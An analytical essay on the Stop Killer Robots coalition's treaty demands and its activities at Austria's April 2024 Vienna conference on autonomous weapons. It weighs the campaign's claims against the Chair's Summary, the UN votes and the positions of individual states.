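# Stop Killer Robots at Austria's 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons

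## What did Stop Killer Robots want, and why did it look to Vienna?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once a person activates them, these weapons select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. In late April 2024 the campaign went to Vienna, where the Austrian government was holding "Humanity at the Crossroads", a two-day conference on how to regulate such weapons. By then, diplomats had been discussing the subject in Geneva for ten years without starting to negotiate a treaty.

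### How an autonomous weapon finds its target

In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), Catherine Connolly, who manages the campaign's research team, describes how an autonomous weapon works. Someone first programs the weapon with a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of thing it should attack. A person then launches it or switches it on. Its sensors collect data from the surroundings, and software compares the data with the profile. The weapon uses force only if they match, and nobody has to approve the shot.

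The user therefore decides to attack a certain kind of target and leaves the details to the machine. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the laws of war, said that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

This definition doesn't depend on artificial intelligence or on how sophisticated the weapon is, so it covers some fairly old hardware. Human Rights Watch wrote in *Killer Robots* (2024) that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but within narrow limits on their type, the area they cover and how long they run. The worry is that those limits are loosening. In the spring of 2024, Connolly knew of no verified report of a weapon in use that both chose its target and attacked at a time and in an area that no human had approved. These two statements,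 both from the same coalition, are a little hard to reconcile.

The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes software that recommends targets to a human officer, because the officer still orders the strike. The campaign has criticised Israel's use of such software in Gaza while saying plainly that it is not an autonomous weapon.

### The treaty the campaign wanted

The coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, and a steering committee of member organisations leads it. The committee includes Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the British weapons-law group Article 36, the Buddhist association Soka Gakkai International, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and lawyers. Some members had campaigned against a weapon before.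 Human Rights Watch, for example, chairs the landmine campaign that led to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. By 2024 the coalition had more than 250 members across 70 countries.

Stop Killer Robots set out its demand most precisely in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024), a few weeks after Vienna. The demand had hardly changed since *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), its pamphlet for policy makers. The campaign wanted a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, prohibit those that target people, and regulate all others. Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and regulations the two-tier approach.

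The case for banning uncontrollable weapons starts from the fact that the laws of war apply to people. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. A user who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot make these judgements, and afterwards it is unclear who should be held responsible for the result. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* gives as examples a weapon whose running time or area of operation nobody can limit, and one that could change its target type mid-mission without human approval.

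The campaign sets out conditions for human control to count as "meaningful". The system must be predictable and reliable, and the user must have a working understanding of how it functions. The user must also understand the setting in which the weapon will operate and be able to limit its use in time and space. Connolly adds a limit on scale, meaning how much force the weapon may apply before a person reassesses the situation. These limits matter because circumstances can change after a person makes a judgement. A road that carries only military vehicles at dawn may carry buses by eight, and a weapon still running then would be acting on a judgement made at dawn. If all the conditions are met, a person should be able to anticipate the effects of an attack, explain them afterwards and bear responsibility for them.

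The campaign puts no numbers on these conditions. The user's understanding must be "sufficient", and the campaign does not say how many minutes or square kilometres would be too many. Connolly accepts that the right mix of controls depends on the context. Richard Moyes of Article 36 had defended this looseness in 2021, arguing that states should not try to define human control before writing the law. He wanted a group of willing states to start drafting, and the treaty would embody what they meant. That is a reasonable way to get talks going, but it also means that agreement on the phrase "meaningful human control" is weak evidence of agreement on what it would forbid.

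The ban on targeting people is the more radical demand, since it would apply even where a human fully controls the weapon. The campaign's main argument for it is moral. A machine that attacks people has to sense, sort and process them as data, and the campaign holds that this reduces a person, whether civilian or soldier, to an object. It uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for the wider pattern of reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. Better sensors would not resolve this objection, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

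Two further arguments do depend on the weapons making mistakes. To find a human target, a weapon must rely on stand-ins such as weight, heat shape, movement or biometric features. But the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and it protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Connolly argues that telling these cases apart takes human judgement, which no machine can be trusted to supply. The second argument is about bias. Automated systems already disproportionately harm racialised and marginalised groups, partly because their data reproduce existing prejudice, and the campaign does not want such systems used to decide who dies.

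For the remaining weapons, which attack objects and which a person can control, the campaign wants "positive obligations", meaning rules on design, development and use that keep this control meaningful in practice. The ICRC had recommended much the same three-part structure in 2021, in places with more detail. It suggested limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, using the weapons only where there are no civilians, and requiring that a human can step in and switch the weapon off.

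### Ten years in Geneva

States had been discussing autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of arms. The talks take place in the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. It made little progress towards binding rules after that, as the German researcher Anja Dahlmann told a webinar summarised in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024), by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP).

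The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that every other country accepts. Human Rights Watch blames "a handful of major military powers" for repeatedly using this rule to stop treaty negotiations. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* names India, Russia and the United States in particular.

The CCW's annual meeting in November 2023 was a fair example of how this works. Russia objected to letting observers, including the ICRC and non-governmental organisations, take part in formal sessions. A full day of argument did not settle this, so the states held the whole meeting in informal mode. They then negotiated the expert group's next mandate behind closed doors, partly after hours, when the UN's energy-saving system reportedly switched off the lights. This account comes from *CCW Operates in the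 Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (2023) by Varella and Acheson, who are critical of the consensus rule, but the United Nations' *Final report* (2023) confirms that the meeting could not agree even on its rules of procedure.

Under the mandate that emerged, the group was to draw up possible elements of an instrument, again by consensus, but "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. The wording allowed either, which is presumably why every state could accept it. The group could draft elements of a treaty but had no authority to negotiate one. It was to meet for ten days a year and finish preferably before the end of 2025.

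Not every state that wanted to stay in Geneva was stalling. Cuba, Guatemala, South Africa and Spain told the November meeting that they supported both a binding instrument and dealing with the issue in the CCW. Belgium had argued two years earlier that the CCW was the right forum because it included all the stakeholders. The campaign replied that some of them did not want a treaty and could veto one. It wanted negotiations in a forum open to all states and to civil society, where no country could block the result, and it thought a UN General Assembly mandate was the best way to achieve this.

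### The route outside the CCW

Austria's foreign ministry had already held an online conference on human control over autonomous weapons on 15 and 16 September 2021. Acheson and Pytlak described it in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (2021). The conference's official purpose was to contribute to the Geneva talks, but the foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, hoped it would be a first step towards a treaty. He also warned of "digital dehumanisation", a term from the campaign.

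Regional meetings followed. In Costa Rica, on 23 and 24 February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué, committing to work for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) argued that the communiqué was valuable partly because it made political work outside the CCW normal and included Caribbean states that had no seat there. Luxembourg held a conference in April 2023, and the Philippines hosted one the same year.

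The declaration closest to the campaign's programme came from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago in September 2023. CARICOM declared that it would work towards a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or uncontrollable, as well as those that apply force against persons, and regulating the others. This matches the campaign's two-tier demand almost clause for clause, which is less surprising given that the campaign was a partner in the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). On 17 and 18 April 2024, less than two weeks before Vienna, the West African bloc ECOWAS met in Sierra Leone and called for "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument, according to Reaching Critical Will's *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024).

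These texts are not binding, and India, Russia and the United States belong to none of the groups that adopted them. But they added to the number of states the campaign could cite in favour of a treaty. By the start of 2024 that number was more than 100, according to the campaign's own research team.

It also had a deadline of 2026. On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked states to open negotiations on a binding instrument and conclude them by that year. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". They had no power to convene the negotiations themselves.

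The General Assembly did have that power, and that autumn Austria brought it the first resolution it had considered on autonomous weapons. People often mix up the results of the two votes that followed. On 1 November 2023, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 22 December, the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The drop in yes votes mostly reflected lower turnout rather than lost support. Ten fewer states took part in the second vote, and the UN General Assembly's roll call shows no vote even for Sierra Leone and Fiji, which had co-sponsored the text.

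Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the resolution in December, while China, Israel and Iran were among those abstaining. Russia had complained in committee that the text sought to undermine the work of the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The wording gives little support to that complaint. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), states stressed the urgency of acting "in particular through" the CCW's expert group in Geneva. They also asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2024. They did not call for treaty negotiations, as the campaign conceded in Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The 152 votes in favour included that of the United States, so they cannot all be read as support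 for a treaty.

In early 2024 no forum had a mandate to negotiate, but the campaign had a UN report to influence and an Assembly debate to prepare for, and Austria's conference would come before both. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian ambassador in charge of disarmament, told the same webinar in April that his government had called the conference because the CCW group's mandate was too narrow and the discussion needed more states and more of civil society. He hoped to create pressure for new rules. The conference would end with a summary by the chair rather than a negotiated outcome, and Austria would send the summary to the Secretary-General for his report. The campaign planned its own forum in Vienna for 28 April, the day before the conference opened, much as it had gathered its members before the meeting in Costa Rica.

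## What did the campaign do and say in Vienna?

### The forum at Palais Wertheim

The campaign held its forum, "Action at the Crossroads", at Palais Wertheim in Vienna on Sunday 28 April 2024, from 10 am to 7 pm. Reaching Critical Will's *2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives the date as 27 April, but Stop Killer Robots' programme for the forum lists Sunday 28 April, and 27 April was a Saturday.

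Accounts of who organised the forum differ a little. According to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*, the campaign ran it with the Austrian Red Cross and PAX, in partnership with the Austrian government. In its announcement, which the website Sharing4Good reposted, the foreign ministry credits only the campaign and calls the forum independent of the ministry's conference. Both accounts can be true, since a government can support an event without deciding what people say there. The ministry also had reason to keep some distance, because the next day it would host governments that opposed a treaty.

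The organisers sorted the sessions into four parallel streams. The art and activism stream was the most playful. Visitors could see "Automated by Design", an exhibition on digital dehumanisation that Identity 2.0 had produced for the campaign with Amnesty International and Soka Gakkai International (SGI). They could also try a virtual-reality piece and have their picture taken with a "friendly robot campaigner".

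A stream called "Not the Terminator" covered what autonomous weapons are, existing "precursor" weapons, and the difficulty of monitoring what militaries develop and use. One of its panels covered the definition of autonomous weapons, including where governments and campaigners still lacked a shared understanding.

The stream on digital dehumanisation covered autonomous weapons alongside automated systems that already harm people in civilian life. It also covered the use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, which does not fit well into the Geneva talks because they are held under the CCW, a treaty about war.

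The stream on new international law was most like a planning meeting. The forum's announcement, *Action at the Crossroads*, promised sessions on how to use government conferences and the UN Secretary-General's consultation to move towards a treaty. In effect, the campaign was briefing its people on how to use the conference that Austria was about to open.

Several sessions show how the campaign expected to win. A workshop on regional approaches used the recent meetings, from Costa Rica to Sierra Leone, as case studies. Another session showed campaigners how lobbying parliaments works in practice. This was a promising route because the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, had already adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, which Connolly cites in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

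The panel "Navigating challenges to international law" addressed why governments should write a new treaty in 2024 when they were already breaking the existing laws of war. The programme lists eroding norms, apathy, "asymmetry in multilateralism" and the need to strengthen humanitarian law among its topics.

Jody Williams joined a conversation in Vienna about why the moment to act was now. She shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The landmine treaty is the precedent Stop Killer Robots most needs, because states negotiated it outside the CCW after talks there had produced only partial limits, and went ahead without the United States, Russia and China.

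Other sessions aimed to widen the coalition. Young campaigners gave short talks, and students ran a workshop called "Is my school building killer robots?", about campaigns for peaceful research at universities and schools. A feminist panel discussed bias, foreign policy and dehumanisation. Participants in the interfaith workshop discussed how to build relationships with religious leaders and how those leaders might influence diplomacy. A representative of the Holy See spoke at the opening of the government conference the next day, which also featured a message from Pope Francis, according to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024).

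The programme records what the organisers planned, but there is much less record of what people said. SGI (2024) reports some of it. SGI representative Sanya Rajpal argued that the law should forbid machines to make life-and-death judgements because they cannot bring ethics or morality to a decision. Her colleague Hayato Yamashita told the interfaith workshop about an "ethical disconnect", an idea from the SGI president Daisaku Ikeda. He said that people who direct an attack from far away lose the human feelings that might restrain them, and war becomes more brutal. That argument also applies to remote-controlled drones, so by itself it isn't a reason to single out autonomous weapons.

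### The conference at the Hofburg

The Austrian government's conference opened the next morning at the Hofburg, the former imperial palace. Delegates had no text to negotiate. Under the provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), the first morning was for ministers and other prominent guests. Four expert panels followed over the two days, each with time for questions, on the future of conflict, legal accountability, human dignity, and relations between people and technology. States and organisations could make statements only on the second afternoon, after which Austria would present its summary.

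In its later submission to the UN, Austria put attendance at over 1,000 people, including delegates from 144 states. Some news reports give about 900 people and 142 or 143 states, probably because the reporters used figures from the first day. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* counts 60 of the campaign's own people among the participants and calls the conference the biggest gathering on autonomous weapons outside the UN up to then. Attending did not commit a state to anything. Russia, China and the United States all attended and spoke.

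None of them had a seat on the two high-level panels that set the tone on the first day. The panellists were ministers or senior officials from Austria, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Norway, Albania, Sri Lanka and Sierra Leone, along with the UN's disarmament chief, the president of the ICRC and two people from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies. This line-up was friendly to the campaign, so the opening speeches are better evidence of what Austria wanted people to hear than of where the 144 states stood.

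Most reporters quoted foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg's line, "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," a reference to the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb and later argued for controls on it. Klare (2024) recounts in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that Schallenberg spoke of a "ring of fire" running from Ukraine through the Middle East to the Sahel. Schallenberg also warned that the time for preventive action was running out, and he appealed to people outside government, in effect including the campaigners in the hall, to raise their voices.

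Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian disarmament ambassador, explained the comparison to Weiss in *At the Crossroads*, an article produced in collaboration with SGI. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he said, scientists such as Oppenheimer and Einstein warned about the weapon and pushed for regulation, and leading AI experts are giving similar warnings today. That history is not very encouraging, because those scientists mostly spoke up after the bombs had fallen, and the international control of atomic energy that Oppenheimer hoped for never came about.

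Schallenberg also used terms more loosely than the campaign usually does. He said that autonomous weapons would soon fill the world's battlefields and that "we already see this" with AI-enabled drones and AI-based target selection. But the campaign's definition excludes target-selection software, and a drone with AI on board may or may not meet it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza made the subject feel urgent in Vienna, but the treaty people were asking for would leave out much of the technology they cited from those wars.

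### Tallinn's keynote and the Red Cross appeal

The keynote speaker was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, invested early in the AI company DeepMind and helped found the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the excerpts DailyAI quotes, he began by asking delegates to be wary of anyone who promises precision from AI. He said a camera system had mistaken a referee's bald head for a football, and self-driving cars had killed pedestrians because they could not recognise jaywalkers. A similar mistake by a weapon, he said, could start a war that nobody intended.

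Tallinn then argued that if engineers solved the problem and built weapons that could tell people apart perfectly, those weapons would make genocide and targeted killing much easier. Someone could set them to look for particular human characteristics, he said.

Tallinn's worry about deliberate misuse adds to the campaign's case against targeting people because it gets stronger as sensors improve, while the campaign's objections about bias and misidentification weaken. His argument doesn't show that a treaty would stop a government bent on genocide, although a treaty might make the weapons scarcer and harder to buy.

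Tallinn also called the CCW "completely paralysed" by its consensus rule, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, agreed and wanted negotiations in the UN General Assembly. He rejected some governments' argument that they cannot regulate what nobody has defined, saying that the treaty on biological weapons has no precise definitions either. He also said a treaty would not stop countries from developing defences against autonomous weapons.

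The campaign's programme got its most authoritative support from Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president. In the text published by the ICRC (2024), she repeated her call for a binding instrument by 2026, with much the same two bans and restrictions the campaign wanted. She said that allegations that armies were already using autonomous weapons were hard to verify, but that they pointed to more complex technology and wider operating limits.

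Spoljaric also answered the doubt about new law that the campaign's panel had raised on Sunday. She said states had adopted seven humanitarian law treaties over the previous three decades, and that these had saved lives even though some states never joined. The treaties had also influenced government policy and the choices of arms manufacturers around the world. This is probably the best argument for a treaty without the major military powers, but it is easier to make for landmines, which a company can stop producing, than for autonomy, which may depend on software and sensors that also have civilian uses.

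Kmentt raised that difficulty himself. He told Tirone (2024), in *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes*, that a "classical approach to arms control doesn't work" because the subject is a combination of dual-use technologies, not a single weapons system. Tirone, reporting for Bloomberg, understood him to mean that countries might have to make do for now with export controls and existing humanitarian law. Kmentt sounded more hopeful when he spoke to Weiss, and described a treaty much like the one the campaign wanted. The two interviews are compatible if he thought a treaty was right but not close. The campaign's proposed treaty is one way around the problem he described, because it is built around how people use a weapon and doesn't need a list of forbidden hardware.

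### Dignity and bias on the second morning

Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* reports that the expert panel on human dignity discussed digital dehumanisation at length on 30 April. Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, argued that systematic killing encourages crude categories of target, and he feared that someone would one day code "military-age male" into a weapon. He thought the operators of such systems would suffer too, because they would hand more and more of their moral judgement to the algorithm.

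Renic conceded that some cases trouble him less, such as a weapon at sea, far from civilians, that attacks uniformed enemies on the deck of a ship. The campaign's ban would cover that case too. To defend the ban there, the campaign would have to rely on its objection to processing people as data and on the risk that the weapon fails to recognise a sailor who is wounded or surrendering.

Fan Yang, a lawyer at Xiamen University, said that engineers cannot completely remove bias from these systems. He thought human control would not solve the problem either, because commanders tend to trust the machine's recommendations. This is a difficulty for the campaign, which relies heavily on human control, but it is also a good reason to want the separate ban on targeting people.

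### The campaign on the floor

The campaign spoke that afternoon. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists 62 speakers, 56 of them from state delegations. The campaign was third, after the Philippines and Mexico, while the other non-governmental organisations had to wait until every government had spoken. This looks like a deliberate courtesy by the hosts. Five months earlier in Geneva, Russia had objected to letting such organisations take part in formal sessions at all.

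It is unclear what the campaign said in its early slot. The list identifies the speaker only as "Ms.", and neither her name nor a text of the statement has been found. The campaign's demand for a treaty was on record elsewhere, but which parts of it she stressed is unknown. She can't have said very much, because the provisional programme allowed two and a half hours for all the statements, or less than two and a half minutes each.

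### What its members added

Article 36 left the fullest record of any member organisation. Its director, Richard Moyes, sat on the expert panel about human control and accountability, where he argued for the campaign's idea of meaningful human control. The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons* reports him saying that a user has to understand the technology, the setting and how the two interact.

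At a side event, Moyes discussed the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons under Article 36 of the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol, after which his organisation is named. Governments that see no need for new law often point to these reviews. Moyes said they would be important for checking weapons against a new treaty but could not meet the new challenges by themselves. His point is fair, because a review applies the law as it stands and cannot add new limits.

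In 2021 Moyes wanted willing states to start drafting. Three years later he told Weiss that "we are not at the stage of drafting treaty text yet" and described the work as building confidence among states, international organisations and civil society that a treaty was possible. He blamed highly militarised states, which he said did not want any constraint, and looked to a wider majority of states to set limits without them.

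His colleague Elizabeth Minor spoke from the floor, and Article 36 published her text as *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation* (Minor, 2024). She told delegates that the groundwork was finished, with a broad shared understanding of what autonomous weapons are, broad agreement on combining prohibitions with positive obligations, and support for a binding instrument from a majority of the world's countries. She argued that willing states should therefore move towards negotiations in a forum where a "highly militarised minority" could not block them.

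Minor argued that if governments did not set rules, rules would emerge anyway from the habits of the countries that used the weapons. A government that puts off a treaty until the technology is clearer may therefore find that other governments have already settled what counts as normal.

Minor was more confident about the level of agreement among states than the rest of her speech supports. She ended by asking states with general concerns about ethics and bias to recognise that weapons targeting people raise the gravest ethical issues and to support a specific ban on them, which would have been unnecessary if they had already agreed on one. The forum's panel on definitions two days earlier also suggests that the campaign saw more work to do. She was careful about Gaza, however, calling Israel's systems "target suggestion systems" and using them as a warning about where military AI was heading,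 not as examples of autonomous weapons.

Two other coalition members, Amnesty International and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a feminist peace organisation, also spoke. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, was on the first expert panel, about emerging technologies and the future of conflict. Near the end, WILPF made a statement from the floor, followed immediately by another Amnesty representative. The text of these two statements, like that of the campaign's own, has not been found. Reaching Critical Will's *WILPF Submission to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* shows WILPF's priorities that year. It covers war profiteering and global inequalities as well as international security and human rights. Tallinn had touched on the profit motive in Vienna when he warned that Silicon Valley's incentives might not match those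 of the rest of humanity.

Human Rights Watch attended but is not on the list of speakers. Two days after the conference, it gave a reason besides vetoes for preferring the General Assembly, which was that talks there could cover subjects the existing discussions had largely overlooked, including human rights law, the spread of the weapons and the danger of an arms race. Steve Goose, Human Rights Watch's arms director, wanted rules for law enforcement as well as war. He also dismissed voluntary codes of conduct. He had some support on this from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who had told the conference that voluntary measures would not be enough to ensure human control.

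Yamashita gave SGI's statement, the last before the closing session. Like Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, he called for a treaty that would both prohibit and regulate. He added that technology should serve the prosperity of humanity as a whole, and that people should never delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. Schallenberg had said much the same about delegation in his opening speech. Taken literally, the principle against delegation goes further than the campaign's own proposal. A weapon that finds and destroys a tank without a human's approval also kills the crew, but the campaign's treaty would class the tank as an object and allow the attack under regulation, as long as a person kept meaningful control.

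## What did the Chair's Summary say, and did it support the campaign's reading?

Alexander Kmentt read out the Chair's Summary in the closing session on 30 April 2024. Andreas Bilgeri, a diplomat at Austria's mission in Geneva who had co-moderated one of the panels, described it in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* as a summary of the expert discussions, which Austria would send to the UN Secretary-General. Stop Killer Robots gave the Summary more weight, headlining its article on the conference "Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law" and quoting the Summary several times in support.

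### What Austria wrote

Some passages could have come from the campaign. Austria wrote that "human control must prevail in the use of force" and that letting machines choose targets and decide who lives or dies challenges the UN Charter and "our global social contract". It also said that technology should empower people, not dehumanise them.

Governments disagreed about whether they needed new law, and Austria argued that they did. The campaign's research team, Automated Decision Research, quotes Austria's position in its *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). Austria wrote that the risks require states to clarify how existing rules apply and also to establish "clear prohibitions and regulations". A government that thinks current law is good enough could agree to the clarification, but not easily to the prohibitions and regulations.

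Article 36 quotes Austria's Summary as describing the targeting of people as "the most pressing ethical issue", while Stop Killer Robots and its research team both quote it as "a most pressing ethical issue". The second version is probably right, because the campaign had good reason to prefer the first and didn't use it. "The" would rank targeting people above every other ethical concern, which is close to the campaign's own view. With either word, the sentence identifies a problem but doesn't call for a ban.

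Austria also warned that weapons that distinguish between groups of people would be prone to bias in their data and algorithms. This concern is narrower than the campaign's. The campaign would also ban a gun that fires at anyone who enters a certain area, and the concern about bias hardly applies to that gun because it doesn't sort people into groups.

On security, Austria listed distance and dehumanisation, a lower political threshold for using force, and the risk of escalation, including through "machine-to-machine interaction". Two sides' weapons might respond to each other so quickly that the fighting grows before any commander decides to escalate. This could happen even with weapons that attack only objects, such as ships or missile launchers, so a ban on targeting people would not prevent it. A treaty would have to address it by limiting the weapons it did not ban.

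The passage closest to an outline of a treaty describes what Austria called a "strong convergence". According to Klare, the convergence was that states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons "that cannot be used in accordance with international law or that are ethically unacceptable", and should appropriately regulate all the others. This is the two-tier approach, but the wording leaves open the hardest question, which is what counts as ethically unacceptable. International law already forbids unlawful uses of any weapon, so a ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully would mostly add clarity. A ban on "ethically unacceptable" weapons could add a great deal, depending on who decides what is unacceptable. The campaign would include every weapon that targets people, but a government that wanted to keep such weapons could include almost none and still agree with the wording.

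Austria was more exact in its own submission to the Secretary-General. It called for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and on weapons that select and attack people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". The campaign believes that any machine that selects people as targets does this. If so, Austria's ban would be as wide as the campaign's. But other governments could use the words "in a manner" to argue that some of these weapons are acceptable.

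The submission is also more specific about human control. Austria's conditions are much like the campaign's, though it mentions limits on the kinds of target a weapon may attack. Austria also wanted people to keep reviewing a system as it changes, including through machine learning. Otherwise, an army might test and approve a weapon but end up using one that behaves differently.

### Whose commitment was it?

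In the sentence most important to the treaty demand, Austria "affirms our strong commitment" to work urgently, with everyone interested, for "an international legal instrument" on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* correctly attributes this to a chair's summary that Austria issued. Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* instead attributes the commitment to "the group", so a reader could easily conclude that everyone in the hall had agreed to it.

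Austria wrote the Summary on its own authority, and the states present did not negotiate it. "Our" therefore referred to Austria and any governments that later chose to join.

Austria invited the states attending to associate themselves with the Summary's "key points", according to Article 36. Three months after the conference, 30 had endorsed the Summary, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a newsletter post in favour of a treaty. Automated Decision Research put the number at 32 in August 2024, less than a quarter of the 144 states that attended.

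Only 32 states endorsed the Summary in those first months, but that number probably understates support for a treaty. Article 36 counted more than 110 states that had already spoken in favour of a legally binding instrument, so many of them evidently did not endorse the Summary, although it asked for something they said they wanted. Some may have disliked part of the text, and others may not have got round to endorsing it. The lack of an endorsement is therefore weak evidence of a state's position on a treaty.

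The campaign's article does not quote the commitment sentence, although it is the best support for the headline. The article also ends by saying that states "must commit to action following Vienna", which fits better with a conference that had not yet produced much commitment. Article 36 was more careful, writing that the Summary highlighted convergences already visible among states and that Vienna had to be a starting point for new rules. Schallenberg had said he hoped for a "spirit of Vienna" that would begin a process.

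### "Legal" and "legally binding"

Supporters of a treaty usually ask for a "legally binding instrument", as the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross did in their joint appeal in October 2023. Austria left the word "binding" out of the Summary.

The omission matters less than it might seem, because "legal instrument" is hard to read as meaning a voluntary declaration, which creates no legal obligations. The mandate of the CCW's expert group referred only to "an instrument", which could be a voluntary declaration. So the Summary went further than the mandate, though it gave a reluctant government a little more room than "legally binding" would have.

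Austria itself clearly meant a treaty. In its submission it promised to promote negotiations for a legally binding instrument, called 2026 an appropriate target date and warned that any further delay would weaken the result. An all-party motion in Austria's parliament on 17 April 2024 urged the government to keep working for a binding treaty. In *Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg Named "Arms Control Person of the Year"*, the Austrian Embassy in Washington later said the discussions in Vienna highlighted the need for "not just a code of conduct, but a legally binding international treaty".

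Austria used softer language in the Summary than in its submission, most likely because it wanted other governments to endorse the Summary. If so, the campaign was right about Austria's intentions, but governments that endorsed the Summary were not quite endorsing Austria's position, and certainly not its deadline.

The softer phrase also appears in RCRC Conference's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a pledge for states and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies to sign at the movement's 34th international conference. Signatories promised to work for "an international legal instrument", again without "binding". The pledge covers weapons that armies cannot use lawfully and with meaningful human control, but it contains no specific ban on targeting people. Its measures of progress would be easy to meet, since they count the meetings signatories attended or organised and the initiatives they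 launched or supported.

### Where the governments stood

The campaign's boldest claim was that the "widespread participation clearly demonstrates the growing consensus" that the world urgently needs new, binding rules.

A government's attendance doesn't show that it supports a treaty, although the campaign's reasoning treats it as evidence of support. Governments go to conferences for many reasons, including to keep an eye on a process they dislike. Australia is on Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers, but it told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it did not support negotiating a binding instrument or starting a parallel process outside the CCW.

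Governments' statements are better evidence of their views than their attendance is. Klare reports that most of the states represented in Vienna supported negotiations for a treaty, and he names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. But he lists Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States as saying that the CCW remained the best place for further discussion. He may be right about "most", but the statements from the floor can't establish it alone, because only 56 state delegations made one. Klare also says that, according to the organisers, the conference reached no conclusion on exactly how to regulate the weapons.

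The supporters included some of Washington's allies. One was Norway, a NATO member, whose state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, was on one of the opening panels. Computer Weekly reports him saying that the existing law is not an "empty room", but that states need a binding instrument to clarify how it applies to these weapons. He also wanted a binding ban on weapons that operate entirely outside human control. Italy had co-sponsored Austria's 2023 UN resolution but still preferred to keep the issue in the CCW.

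Klare's two lists combine the question of whether to have a treaty with the question of where to negotiate it, so they don't cleanly separate the states for a treaty from those against. Chile is on the pro-treaty list, and its submission to the Secretary-General supported a binding instrument, but as a new protocol to the CCW, which it considered the most appropriate framework. Bulgaria also wanted a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations. According to the United Nations (2024) record of a meeting of the CCW's expert group, a number of delegations called for negotiations on a sixth protocol.

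The submissions that governments sent to the Secretary-General give a fuller picture than the speeches. Automated Decision Research counted 58 from states and groups of states, of which 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Thirty-five clearly supported a binding instrument and 27 called the CCW the preferable or appropriate forum, so at least four of the 58 must have done both. Only 12 mentioned the need to ban weapons that target people.

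The 58 include regional declarations and the Vienna Summary itself, so some countries are counted more than once. Only 49 submissions came from individual states, and the governments that made them are probably not typical. Even so, the figures suggest that support was widest for the general idea of rules, narrower for making them binding, and quite limited for the ban that matters most to the campaign.

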